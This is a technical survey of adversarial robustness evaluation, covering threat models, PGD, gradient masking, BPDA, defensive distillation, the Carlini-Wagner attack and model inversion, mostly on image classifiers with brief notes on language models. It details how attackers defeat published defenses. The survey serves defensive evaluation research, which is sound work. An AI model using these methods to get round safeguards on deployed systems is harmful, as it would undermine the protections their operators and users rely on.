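# Evaluating Adversarial Defenses and the History of Broken Defenses

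## Adversarial examples, threat models and attack budgets

An adversarial defense is a method for keeping a machine-learning model correct, or within its rules, when someone deliberately chooses inputs to make it fail. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign a picture a label such as "cat" or "stop sign", though in recent years much of it has moved to language models. Since 2016, researchers have published many defenses that did well in tests, and other researchers have broken many of them soon afterwards, in a fair number of cases with attacks that already existed. To understand how this happens, readers need to know what an attack is, what limits the attacker works under, and what a robustness figure measures.

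Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They found that changes a person could hardly see could make a network mislabel an image it had classified correctly. Random noise was much less effective. On handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1) made the digits nearly unreadable but left accuracy at 51%, while adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

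Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that neural networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for many tiny input changes to add up to a large effect. A linear classifier multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products. Changing one value by a tiny amount ε barely changes the sum, but changing all n values by ε, each in the direction that raises the sum, increases it by ε·m·n, where m is the average absolute weight. The increase therefore grows with the number of pixels, and images have thousands, even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

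### The definition and its distances

Take a classifier f that gives each possible label k a score f_k(x) and answers with the highest-scoring label. For an image x with true label y, the attacker looks for an x′ such that

$$\arg\max_k f_k(x') \neq y \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_p \leq \epsilon .$$

*SDM* (2026), a paper on measuring robustness, uses this form, which has changed little in a decade. Here ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. The subscript p determines how that change is measured.

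Attack budgets are most often set in l∞ or l2 distance. The l∞ distance is the largest change to any single value in the image, so an l∞ budget limits the size of each change but not the number of values changed. The l2 distance is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, also used l0, the number of altered pixels, and acknowledged that none of the three perfectly measures how different two images look to people.

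The most common budget in this literature is l∞ with ε = 8/255. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. This budget therefore lets the attacker change every colour value of every pixel by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. For example, a red value of 120 can become any value from 112 to 128. Some authors keep the original scale and write the same budget as ε = 8.

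An l2 budget differs in that the attacker can concentrate it on a few values. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, for a total of 3,072 values. With an l2 budget of 1.0 on the 0-to-1 scale, the attacker could move a single value across its full range or move all 3,072 by about 4.6 levels on the 0-to-255 scale. A robustness figure can't be interpreted without its distance and its ε, and figures under different distances can't be compared directly.

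### Projected gradient descent

The usual way to look for x′ is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard test. It relies on the loss L, the number that training pushes down and that is high when the model is wrong. The attacker leaves the model's weights θ alone and changes the image so as to push L up:

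$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

In order, the attack does the following.

1. Start at a random point inside the budget around x.
2. Run the model and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each input value, which tells the attacker whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss.
3. Keep only the sign of each gradient, and move each value by a fixed step α in that direction.
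4. Project: wherever a value has left the budget, put it back at the edge (this is Π, with S the set of allowed changes). Values must also stay valid pixel values.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end check whether the label is wrong.

Suppose the red value of 120 starts at 123, with steps of 2 and a budget of 8. If its gradient stays positive, it moves to 125, 127 and then 129, which the projection cuts back to 128, where it stays. Taking the sign makes sense under l∞ because each value has its own budget, and using less than the full amount gains the attacker nothing. For l2, the attacker steps along the gradient itself and shrinks the whole perturbation when it gets too long. The older fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes a single step of the full size ε.

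PGD tries to maximize a non-concave loss, so it isn't guaranteed to find the maximum. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points around each of several test images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated maxima with higher loss might exist. Their evidence covers only the networks they trained. A defense can also make the gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples, in which case PGD fails even though the network isn't robust.

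### The threat model

A threat model defines the attacker's goals, knowledge and permitted actions. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat it as part of the defense. Evaluators still cite these guidelines, which were written by nine researchers from Google Brain, MIT and the University of Tübingen, several of whom had built or broken defenses. Most of the document is a checklist of mistakes to avoid. The researchers warn that following the whole checklist does not prove a defense is robust, and that some of the strongest defenses of the time did not follow all of it.

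A threat model starts with the attacker's goal. An untargeted attacker wants any wrong label, while a targeted attacker wants a particular one. Often only one kind of error helps the attacker. For example, a malware writer wants a detector to label malware as harmless, and gains nothing when it flags a harmless program.

The threat model also defines how much the attacker may change the input, usually with a distance and a bound ε, but sometimes with more elaborate limits. *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) caps the change to each coordinate and also caps the average change across the image at 4/255. For a model that reads both images and text, the threat model must also specify which of the two the attacker can change. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) lets the attacker change only the image and keeps the text prompt fixed.

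Descriptions of threat models tend to be vague about what the attacker knows, so it helps to list each item: the network's architecture, its weights, the training data and, if the defense makes random choices, how it draws them or even the draws themselves. It also helps to state whether a query returns a full set of scores or just a label. White-box access means full knowledge of the model and the defense. At the other end of the scale, in the setting of *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026), the attacker sends an image to something like an online service and gets back only the top label. "Black-box" normally refers to that end, but usage varies. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of defenses that work by compressing images, the "black-box" attacker does not know that the defense exists but may use the gradients of the classifier behind it.

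The guidelines by Carlini and colleagues follow Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which assumes that the attacker knows the method and only a small key stays secret. Under the guidelines, the secret should be easy to replace and impossible to extract through queries. Fresh randomness for every input meets these requirements, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker who can work out the expected output can subtract it from the observed output to recover the vector.

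### The perturbation budget and the computing budget

The threat model defines which altered images count, but not how the attacker finds them, and many evaluations go wrong on this second point without anyone noticing. The perturbation budget is part of the threat model, whereas whoever runs the test sets the computing budget (how many gradient steps and restarts), which is limited because computers cost money.

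Measured robustness can depend heavily on the attack budget. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits to resist l∞ changes of up to 0.3. It kept 93.2% accuracy against PGD with 40 steps and one start, but 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, their network scored 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% against the single-step attack, 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20. For each dataset, the network and perturbation budget were the same across attacks, so the additional images misclassified under stronger attacks already had adversarial examples within the budget that the weaker attacks missed.

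Showing that a defense holds against 20 attack steps does not show that it holds against more. Carlini and colleagues observe that few reasonable threat models include an attacker who can compute 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000. Each step takes about one forward and one backward pass through the network. An evaluator attacking thousands of test images has a reason to limit the number of steps, but a real attacker may need only one image. They report that at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, white-box attacks generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps of size 1, though they cite a case that took a million. To check for convergence, they suggest doubling the number of steps and seeing whether the attack succeeds on more images.

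Mądry and colleagues compared restricting attackers to gradient-based methods with the limit cryptographers place on an adversary's computation. The comparison makes the machine-learning limit look stronger than it is. Cryptographers choose keys long enough that no computer can carry out the best known attack, whereas an attacker can feasibly run 2,000 gradient steps instead of 20. A limit on queries can reasonably be part of a threat model because the defender can enforce it, for instance by closing the account of someone who sends too many.

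### What makes a claim testable

A robustness claim is testable if it is specific enough for an experiment to contradict it, such as "this classifier keeps at least 45% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set under any l∞ change of up to 8/255, against an attacker who knows everything about it." The claim "this classifier is robust" is too vague to test. Arithmetic alone can refute some claims. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper reporting 70% accuracy at an l∞ budget of 0.7, but a budget of 0.5 already lets an attacker turn every image into the same flat grey, so no classifier could tell the images apart.

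To break a defense, an attack must also stay within the threat model the defense claims. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defense that claims to withstand l2 changes of up to 1.5. Fooling it with l∞ changes below 0.1 is informative but does not break it, because such changes can be far larger in l2 terms (up to about 5.5 on a CIFAR-10 image).

Within a threat model, refuting a robustness claim is much easier than establishing one. A single adversarial example inside the budget refutes the claim that none exists for that image, and anyone can check it by measuring the distance and running the classifier. A failed attack doesn't establish the claim, because a different attack might succeed. Carlini and Wagner note that an attack gives an upper bound on robustness and that only a proof gives a lower bound. Their example was defensive distillation, which retrains a network on softened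 labels and had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. They wrote three new attacks, one for each distance metric, that succeeded on 100% of images.

An adaptive attack is designed after the defense is fixed, with knowledge of how it works and no limits except those in the threat model. A static attack is reused without regard to the defense under test. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, explain the difference by which side moves first. An attacker who must commit to a procedure that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and train on. An attacker who moves second can look for the weaknesses that remain. Carlini and colleagues consider a defense's success against static attacks necessary but of "very limited utility".

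### Scoring each input by its worst case

Evaluators usually run several attacks, and the way they combine them changes the result. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly. Attack A breaks 40 of those 90, attack B breaks 35, and 55 are broken by at least one of the two.

| Outcome for the image | Images |
|---|---|
| Wrong before any attack | 10 |
| Only attack A succeeds | 20 |
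| Only attack B succeeds | 15 |
| Both succeed | 20 |
| Neither succeeds | 35 |

Attack A alone leaves 50 images correctly classified, B alone leaves 55, and only 35 survive both. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the model still gets right after the worst attack on each one. An attacker can try both attacks on each image and keep whichever works, so robust accuracy here is 35%, whereas reporting only the strongest single attack would give 50%. Carlini and colleagues ask for the per-example figure for the same reason. For the CIFAR-10 network above, that figure can be at most 45.8%, the accuracy under one attack.

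The attack success rate for the same experiment is 61% (55 of 90) over the images the model originally classified correctly and 55% over all 100 images. Papers use both denominators, so they need to state which one.

### Whether small pixel changes are the right problem

Gilmer and colleagues thought research on adversarial examples had drifted away from security. By their count, well over fifty papers followed the same "standard rules", in which the attacker receives a random image from the data and may change it by at most ε in an l_p norm, and the evaluator counts the errors. They looked for a real system whose attacker would need a change that nobody could notice, and found no compelling case. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter can crop the picture or film a television screen, because the viewers don't mind. A spammer writes the message from scratch, so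 has no original to resemble. The literature's favourite example is a subtly altered stop sign that fools a self-driving car, but an attacker could knock the sign over instead.

The l_p distances are also a poor measure of how similar two images look to people. Shifting an image by one pixel is nearly invisible, but it moves most images a large l_p distance, whichever p is used. Gilmer and colleagues tested the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, the strongest of its kind, with changes that left the digit legible. Altering only background pixels reduced its accuracy to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle, which requires no knowledge of the network, took a median of six tries to cause an error.

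Carlini and colleagues accept that l_p budgets are "highly limited", but argue that a model which fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail under looser and more realistic rules, so the small problem has to be solved first. This argument holds when the realistic attacker can also make the tiny changes. It is weaker for an attacker with a can of paint, who cannot control individual pixels. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument with hindsight in *Position*. They say the l_p ball was a necessary but not sufficient condition, and that it allowed researchers to compare methods quantitatively. They also concede that the problem remains largely unsolved.

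Even in the toy problem, computing l_p robustness exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 defenses whose published figures were overturned by later work. This was possible because the problem was precisely defined. Given an image, a label and an ε, researchers can settle whether an attack succeeded by running the model once. With language models, Rando and colleagues point out, the attacker can usually write anything, and whether an answer counts as harmful is a matter of judgement, so two researchers can disagree about whether an attack succeeded.

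## Gradient masking and obfuscated gradients

Gradient masking occurs when a defense makes the gradient useless to PGD without removing the adversarial examples. Accuracy under PGD alone can't distinguish gradient masking from real robustness.

The simplest example is a classifier that rounds every pixel value before passing the image to its network. A tiny change to a pixel leaves the rounded value the same, so the loss doesn't change and the gradient is exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to step in. The network is still as fragile as before, because a change large enough to cross a rounding boundary still reaches it.

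Gradient masking can also arise by accident. Engineers often store a network's numbers at low precision to save memory. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026), which covers models running on local devices, describes how this rounding makes gradients vanish or turn chaotic, while attacks computed on a full-precision copy still work against the rounded network.

### Attacking through a substitute model

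Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) introduced the term "gradient masking" in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. In the paper's attack, the attacker sees only the labels that a target model returns. The attacker collects a small set of images (100 in some experiments), labels them with the target, and trains a substitute network on the results. The attacker then shifts the images along the substitute's gradients to make new ones, labels those with the target, and retrains the substitute. After a few rounds, the attacker computes adversarial examples on the substitute and sends them to the target. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one model also fools another.

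An attack computed on a substitute model doesn't use the target's own gradient, so masking that gradient doesn't help the defense. Papernot and colleagues tried this attack on defensive distillation, a retraining scheme that Carlini and Wagner later broke with stronger direct attacks. The fast gradient sign method failed when they computed it on the distilled network itself but succeeded when they computed it on a substitute. They hypothesized that this happened because distillation shrinks the gradients near the training images, and the substitute had not been distilled.

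They also trained networks on single-step adversarial examples of a fixed size. When a network trained at size 0.15 was attacked at 0.3, examples computed directly on it succeeded 10.12% of the time, compared with 38.54% for examples computed on the substitute. The attacker who knew less did better, which should not happen if the direct attack is working properly. When a network trained at 0.3 was attacked at 0.4, the direct attack did better, as expected, succeeding 29.56% of the time compared with 10.30% for the substitute.

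Carlini and colleagues recommend routinely checking a defense with a transfer attack, using a substitute model that is as similar to the defended model as possible and trained on the same data. If the defense adds layers to an ordinary network, that network is a good substitute to start with. Examples that fool several substitutes at once transfer even better.

### Shattered, stochastic, and vanishing or exploding gradients

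In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) distinguished two causes of gradient masking. A network can learn to give misleading gradients during training, or the design of the defense can make useful gradients unavailable regardless of training. They called the second case obfuscated gradients and identified three types.

- **Shattered gradients** are nonexistent or incorrect. The usual cause is an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding, but numerical instability can also do it. So can a chain of differentiable operations if following its gradient does not lead to a higher loss overall.
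- **Stochastic gradients** come from a defense that makes random choices when it classifies an image. The attacker computes a gradient for one draw, and the defense classifies the image with another.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very long computations, typically a defense that runs a network repeatedly and feeds each output back in. Multiplying many derivatives together gives a number too small or too large to use.

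Each type has its own remedy. For stochastic gradients, the attacker uses Expectation over Transformation, which averages over many random draws. For vanishing or exploding gradients, the attacker can optimize a different variable. If the defense first runs x through a long procedure g, the attacker looks for a differentiable function h whose outputs g leaves unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z), and then optimizes z. The gradient no longer has to pass through g. For shattered gradients, the attacker uses the Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA).

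### The study of nine defenses

To find out how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues examined the defenses accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. They kept the nine that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, excluding two with provable claims and one that claimed only black-box security. One of the nine was a measure for detecting adversarial examples, which its creators said they had not meant as a defense.

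"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" attacked each defense under the threat model in the defense's own paper, with the same dataset, distance metric and perturbation budget. The attacker knew the architecture, the weights and the distribution of any random choices, but not the values drawn. Each attack ran gradient descent until it converged, which took between 100 and 10,000 steps. On ImageNet, the attacks had the harder task of forcing a randomly chosen wrong label on each of 1,000 images.

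Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of them completely, reducing their accuracy to between 0% and 9%. These six included defenses that transform the image, drop neurons at random or resize the image at random, as well as PixelDefend, which uses a generative model to clean the image. The seventh, Defense-GAN, cleans images in a similar way, and their attack on it succeeded only 45% of the time. The two defenses that withstood the attacks were both forms of adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples.

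All nine papers had argued that their methods withstood adaptive, white-box attacks, so their creators had at least tried to anticipate an informed attacker.

### Deriving the approximation

Many defenses put a preprocessing step g in front of an existing classifier f, so that the defended classifier is f(g(x)). By the chain rule, its gradient at an image x̂ is

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} = J_g(\hat{x})^\top \, \nabla_z f(z)\big|_{z=g(\hat{x})}$$

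where J_g is the matrix of derivatives of g. The last factor is an ordinary network gradient and causes no trouble. If g rounds pixels, however, J_g is zero almost everywhere, and the whole product is zero with it.

A preprocessing step has to keep the image recognizable, so g(x) ≈ x. The simplest BPDA attack takes this literally and replaces J_g with the derivative of the identity function, which is 1 for each pixel:

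$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker preprocesses the image, computes the classifier's gradient at the preprocessed image, and uses that gradient to update the original image.

Two functions with nearly equal values can have completely different derivatives. Rounding, for example, is close to the identity everywhere but has slope zero almost everywhere. An attacker can still use the identity's slope of 1 in place of rounding's because the perturbation budget allows more than infinitesimal changes. Over a distance longer than one rounding step, the rounded value rises about as fast as the original, so the identity's slope is more useful.

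The general version of BPDA works when a layer fⁱ anywhere in the network lacks useful gradients. The attacker chooses a differentiable function g with g(x) ≈ fⁱ(x), runs fⁱ on the forward pass, and uses g only on the backward pass. Using g on both passes optimizes against a different model from the deployed one, and Athalye and colleagues found it many times less effective against one defense and ineffective against another. BPDA's gradients are approximate, so the attack often needs more steps than usual.

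### Thermometer encoding

Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, hoped to break the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. They replaced each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones. With l levels, entry k of the row is

$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

With ten levels, a pixel value of 0.62 becomes 1111110000, because it exceeds the first six thresholds, 0.1 to 0.6. A slightly higher or lower value gives the same ten digits, so the derivative of the encoding is zero there.

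Buckman and colleagues reported raising the best CIFAR-10 accuracy under the strongest known white-box attack from 50.00% to 79.16%. They built an attack that works on the discrete codes, Logit-Space Projected Gradient Ascent, and reached the higher figure by combining the encoding with adversarial training against that attack.

For BPDA, Athalye and colleagues used a smooth version of the encoding on the backward pass:

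$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1)$$

For 0.62 this gives 0.52, 0.42, 0.32, 0.22, 0.12, 0.02 and then four zeros. Rounding every entry up gives back 1111110000. (Their paper prints the operation as "floor", which would round them all down to zero.) Each positive entry has a slope of 1, so the approximate gradient for the pixel is the sum of the network's gradients at the entries that are switched on. If switching off the sixth entry would raise the loss, the sum may be negative, and the attack then lowers the pixel. A budget of 0.031 is enough to lower it from 0.62 to 0.589, which switches off the sixth entry.

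The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l∞ budget of 0.031.

| Model | Attack on the discrete codes | BPDA |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding alone | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

Athalye and colleagues reproduced the 80% accuracy before reducing it to 30% with their own attack, so the original measurement was correct for the original attack. Ordinary adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%, so adding the encoding made the network less robust. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the encoded network being trained against a comparatively weak attack.

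### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues also listed ways to notice masking without first designing a new attack, starting with four comparisons and a closely related fifth.

1. One-step attacks beat iterative attacks. An iterative attack with full access searches more thoroughly than a single step, so it should do at least as well. If it does worse, it has probably become stuck at a local optimum.
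2. Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks. A white-box attacker can always ignore the extra information and run the black-box attack. If knowing more leads to a worse result, the gradient is misleading the attack.
3. Attacks with an unlimited budget don't reach 100% success. With no limit, the attacker can replace the picture with anything at all, so every classifier should fall to zero. An attack that fails even then is failing for reasons of its own.
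4. Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. If sampling 100,000 or more random points within the budget finds an error, a working gradient attack should have found one too.
5. A larger budget doesn't increase success. Every change allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one.

The thermometer paper's results showed the second of these signs. Adversarial examples generated on an ordinary adversarially trained model reduced the defended model's accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

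A defense that shows none of the signs may still be masking its gradients. Most of the signs come from comparing one attack with another, and if every attack fails for its own reason, the comparison looks normal. Random noise rarely fools a network, so a failed random search is weak evidence against masking. A transfer attack may fail because the evaluator picked an unsuitable substitute model. Athalye and colleagues acknowledge that their list may not cover every case, and *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) describes one outside their three types. Label smoothing, a common training trick that sets the target for the correct label slightly below 100%, can mask gradients unintentionally.

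Gradient masking also affects numerical scores used in place of attacks, such as CLEVER, which is meant to estimate the smallest change that would fool a network. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) used a staircase function to show that masking inflates this score, just as it inflates the robustness measured by attacks. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) proposes treating masking as a matter of degree, which seems right because a defense may have some real robustness and also mask some gradients.

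Recent papers nevertheless use the list as evidence of soundness. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that attacks improve with more iterations and that a black-box attack does worse than the white-box ones. *Fluently Lying* (2026), which studies an object detector, relies partly on the finding that white-box attacks have a large effect and transfer attacks almost none. This is the expected result when gradients aren't masked, but it would also appear if examples made on other detectors didn't transfer to an unusual design. The paper leaves query-based attacks and a full adaptive evaluation to future work.

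*DRIFT* (2025) checks the gradient more directly, against the loss itself. The test moves an image a small distance in a random direction and compares the measured slope of the loss with the slope the gradient predicts. The mismatch was between 0.001 and 0.01, and the median length of the gradient was 1.67. Whether that mismatch is small depends on whether it is relative or absolute. A random direction in a 224 × 224 colour image is nearly perpendicular to any given gradient, so the slope along it would typically be about 0.004, and an absolute mismatch of 0.001 to 0.01 would be comparable to the slope itself. Even an exactly correct gradient describes the loss only in the immediate neighbourhood of the image, so following it may not lead to an adversarial example.

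### Why adversarial training held

The adversarial training used by Mądry and colleagues has no rounding, no randomness at test time and no long computation in front of the classifier. Athalye and colleagues also note that gradient attacks on it succeed on many images, and that Mądry and colleagues had already run all the tests on the list. Against the new attacks it kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031. The other defense that held up, cascade adversarial training, adds adversarial examples made on a first network to the training of a second. It held up to a far weaker claim of about 16% accuracy at half that budget.

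Adversarial training can mask gradients too if the attack used in training is weak. Tramèr and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that training against the one-step fast gradient sign method has two quite different solutions. The network can become robust, so that no nearby image has a high loss, or it can arrange for the one-step attack to produce harmless images:

$$L(\theta, x_{\text{FGSM}}, y) \ll \max_{\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x', y)$$

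Even undefended models could classify the one-step examples made on such networks, which is evidence that this second, "degenerate" solution occurs in practice. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) tracked the same effect during training. Early on, one-step examples raised the loss about as much as PGD examples did. Later a large gap opened as the loss surface became sharply curved around the training images. Networks trained on PGD examples showed only a small gap throughout. *On Norm-Agnostic Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019) describes two remedies. One is to train against a multi-step attack, which takes more computing time. The other is to add examples made on other networks, which the network in training cannot influence.

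### Masking in recent work

Multi-step training doesn't eliminate the risk. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, cites Li and colleagues, who found that certain training settings cause masking in TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, and so inflate its measured robustness. It also cites Kassis and colleagues, who traced apparent robustness in defenses that clean images with diffusion models to incorrectly computed gradients.

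The same problem occurs in privacy research. In a model inversion attack, someone with full access to a face classifier tries to reconstruct a recognizable face of a person in its training data. The usual method, the Plug-and-Play Attack, searches the faces an image generator can produce, following the classifier's gradient towards the chosen person. Several defenses alter the classifier to make this search less effective. Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, noticed that evaluators often ran the attack at its published settings, even when the defense had changed the gradients those settings were chosen for.

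They kept the classifier and the generator fixed, but multiplied the initial learning rate, which sets the step size, by ten and replaced the loss. One of their replacement losses sets the target for the chosen person slightly above 100%, so the gradient doesn't fade as the classifier becomes certain. The table gives the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier recognized as the right person, for a ResNet-152 network trained on FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs.

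| Model | Standard attack | Strongest of the three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 82.3% | 96.9% |
| TL-DMI | 15.1% | 45.9% |
| Trap-MID | 40.1% | 87.3% |
| NegLS | 10.5% | 69.2% |

Under the changed attack, Trap-MID leaked more than an undefended model did under the standard attack. Among the models that leaked more under the changed attack, leakage rose by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59. Smith and colleagues found the largest increases among the defenses that had reported the strongest privacy.

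All three defenses in the table still leaked less than the undefended model under the same attacks. The result also varies by dataset. On CelebA, another set of celebrity faces, the figure for NegLS rose only from 34.0% to 35.9%. Useless gradients were not always the reason the standard attack did poorly. Under that attack, the gradients of NegLS already traced the eyes, nose and mouth, but the attack failed to use this information. The original evaluation of NegLS had included a higher learning rate and a different loss, but only separately.

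## Attack settings that make an evaluation weak or strong

An attack can fail because the evaluator chose poor settings. The main settings are the loss the attack maximizes, the size and number of its steps, the number of restarts, and whether it aims for a particular wrong label. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) reports that the same network, trained on handwritten digits, had 70.6% accuracy under PGD with common default settings and 5.0% under PGD with better settings and the same perturbation budget.

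### Loss functions and saturation

A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. PGD usually maximizes the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability p. With two classes, only the gap g between the correct logit and the wrong one matters:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}, \qquad L = -\log p, \qquad \frac{dL}{dg} = p - 1 .$$

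At a logit gap of 1, the gradient has size 0.27. At a gap of 20, the wrong class's probability and the size of the gradient are both about 2 × 10⁻⁹. In 32-bit arithmetic, the largest number below 1 is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ away from 1, so the computer rounds the correct class's probability p to exactly 1 and the gradient p − 1 becomes exactly 0. This is called loss saturation. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so it could still take a full step with a gradient of size 2 × 10⁻⁹, but it takes no step when the gradient is exactly 0.

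Some code computes the gradient without the subtraction and keeps the tiny value. This works until the gap reaches about 104, when the wrong class's probability itself rounds to zero.

A margin loss avoids the problem by working on the logits directly. The simplest version is the wrong logit minus the correct one, which is −g. Its gradient with respect to the gap has size 1 whether the gap is 2 or 200. (The DLR loss in AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks, is a rescaled margin loss.)

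### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and others proposed in 2015, produced saturated networks as a side effect. It uses a softmax with a temperature T:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(z, T)_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

1. Train a network at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Record the probabilities it gives for the training images. For a handwritten 7, these "soft labels" might be 80% for seven and 20% for one.
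3. Train a second network of the same shape on the soft labels, at the same temperature.
4. Classify new images with the second network at temperature 1.

Soft labels were meant to reduce overfitting and with it the network's blind spots. But a network that trains with its logits divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger, and step 4 removes the division. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports that the absolute values of the logits add up to 5.8 on average for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one.

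Defensive distillation looked better as the temperature rose. The original evaluation used an attack that alters a few pixels at a time, and its success rate on handwritten digits fell from 91% at temperature 1 to 24% at 5 and 0.5% at 100. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) then reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defense also stopped the fast gradient sign method. Both attacks failed because they relied on gradients that had vanished.

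Carlini and Wagner fixed the pixel attack by dividing the logits by T again before the softmax, taking the gradient of the softmax output, and simplifying the rule for choosing pixels. On a network distilled at temperature 100, these small changes raised the success rate from 0.45% to 96.4%, with about 36 pixels altered per image on average. On an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded on 86% of images and needed 45 pixels. They concede that this comparison isn't entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks. Dividing by T did not make the fast gradient sign method effective, and they could not explain why.

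### The Carlini–Wagner attack

A month later, Carlini and Wagner published the more general attacks that succeeded on every image. The l2 version looks for a change δ that solves

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

where Z gives the logits and t is the label the attacker wants. The first term keeps the change small. The second is a margin loss, which stays positive as long as some other label scores higher than t.

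The constant c balances the two terms. If c is too small, the image hardly moves, and if it is too large, distance has almost no effect on the search. The attack therefore runs 20 rounds of binary search for the smallest c that succeeds, with 10,000 gradient steps in each round. It can also restart from random points no farther from the original image than the closest adversarial example found so far. To keep pixel values valid, the attack writes each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimizes w.

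Carlini and Wagner chose f by comparing seven candidates on an undefended digit network. Two candidates used the same margin, one computed on the logits and the other on the probabilities. When the attack had to reach the most difficult wrong label for each image, the logit version always succeeded, while the probability version succeeded between 18% and 53% of the time, depending on how the attack kept the pixels valid. Cross-entropy also always succeeded, but its changes to the images were at least a quarter larger than the logit version's.

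They attribute the difference to c. The gradient of a probability-based loss is around 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and around 2⁻¹ near the adversarial example, so a value of c large enough to start the search is far too large by the end.

Raising the distillation temperature had no effect on the size of the change the new l2 attack needed to fool a digit network (correlation −0.05). On CIFAR-10, distillation raised the average l2 change needed from 0.33 to 0.60. Spread evenly over the image, a change of 0.60 moves each colour value by less than 3 on a scale of 0 to 255.

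The attack continues until the target label's score exceeds every other label's by κ. Carlini and Wagner used this parameter to break distillation a second time, by transferring adversarial examples from an ordinary network. All the examples transferred at κ = 40, and κ = 20 was enough between two ordinary networks.

### Step size, number of steps and restarts

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow proposed adversarial logit pairing (ALP) in 2018. ALP trains a network to give similar logits for an image and its adversarial version. They claimed 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 16/255 against attacks that target a randomly chosen wrong label, and measured 1.5% for ordinary adversarial training.

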